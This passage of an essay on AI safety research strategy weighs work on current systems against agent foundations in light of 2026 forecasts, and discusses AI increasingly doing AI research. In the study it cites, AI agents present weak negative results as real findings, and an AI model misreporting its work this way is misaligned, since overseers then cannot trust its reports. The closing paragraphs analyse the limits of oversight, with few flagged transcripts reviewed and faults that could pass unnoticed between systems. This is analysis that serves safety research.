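- **Crowding.** The model picks one winner, but the first ten people in a neglected subject usually add more than ten extra people in a crowded one. Agent foundations now attracts very little work, so a few more researchers there might be worthwhile even if current-system work is better on average.
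- **Repeated changes.** A method that survives one change may not survive the next.
- **Switching.** Researchers can move when a change arrives and take their skills with them.

### What the 2026 forecasts change

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

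Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

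That miss is a good reason for them to change their forecasts, but also for others not to rely too much on the new ones. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Ord, who remains less convinced, said in July 2026 in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that transformative AI was likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work.

A shorter deadline favours current systems because it leaves less time for a change in method. At one change every six years, p is 0.28 over two years and 0.86 over twelve. Someone who thinks the two deadlines equally likely should use the average, 0.57, which is almost exactly the threshold. Christiano's point about timing would then be enough to favour current systems, because research is worth more if the deadline is close.

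### When AI does the research

The calculation assumes that methods keep changing at their historical rate, which may be wrong if AI speeds up research. If changes came 1.7 times as often, the average gap between them would fall from six years to three and a half, and p over three years would rise from 0.39 to 0.57. At ten times the historical rate, one year would bring as many changes as ten years used to, so a short deadline would no longer protect work on current systems.

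Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes several ways to track how quickly AI is taking on this work. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report on the results, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

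If the share of tasks that Claude leads follows a logistic curve, its growth from 1% to 26% in six months implies a rise from 10% to 90% in about seven months, compared with three to four years for deep learning in computer vision. The comparison is rough because one figure counts tasks and the other counts papers, and Claude's share could level off. Claude itself rated the roughly 15,000 tasks, which came from the company's internal records. A count of tasks doesn't show how much each one contributed to progress.

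AI could lead many tasks without finding new methods any faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave each agent six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed their approach. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats. A second system, built on a different company's model, failed in much the same ways.

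There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, the results suggest that in mid-2026 AI was better at carrying out research than at recognising when to abandon an approach. If so, AI may at first speed up improvements to existing methods more than the discovery of new ones, and p would rise less than the overall pace of progress.

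AI could also raise τ. Moving a safety method to a new system is largely engineering, such as rewriting equations, training new probes and rerunning old tests. Agents that can do this unaided would make direct transfer easier. But someone still has to notice when a method runs smoothly and gives the wrong answer, as relevance propagation did on Mamba. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested presented weak negative results as real findings, so they might miss such a failure. The human experts who caught these faults had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that people checking an AI's safety research on a new kind of system would not have.

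Indirect transfer depends even more on such checks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software selects the highest-priority transcripts for review, which is better than sampling at random, but it means most of the checking already depends on AI. If the systems that do the research and the checking share a fault, they could pass it on to their successors before anyone notices, and τ could even be negative.

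The safety lag might shrink if AI takes over the engineering, but a lag of any given length would become more dangerous. If AI progress doubled in speed, AI would advance as far during a six-month lag as it used to in a year, so safety researchers would have to respond twice as fast to stay the same distance behind.

Fast engineering doesn't help outsiders who don't know that a method has changed. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff, so some outsiders might learn of a new method early. Telling everyone else would be harder. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other companies speed up their AI development. It would presumably remove a description of a new and better way to build AI for the same reason.
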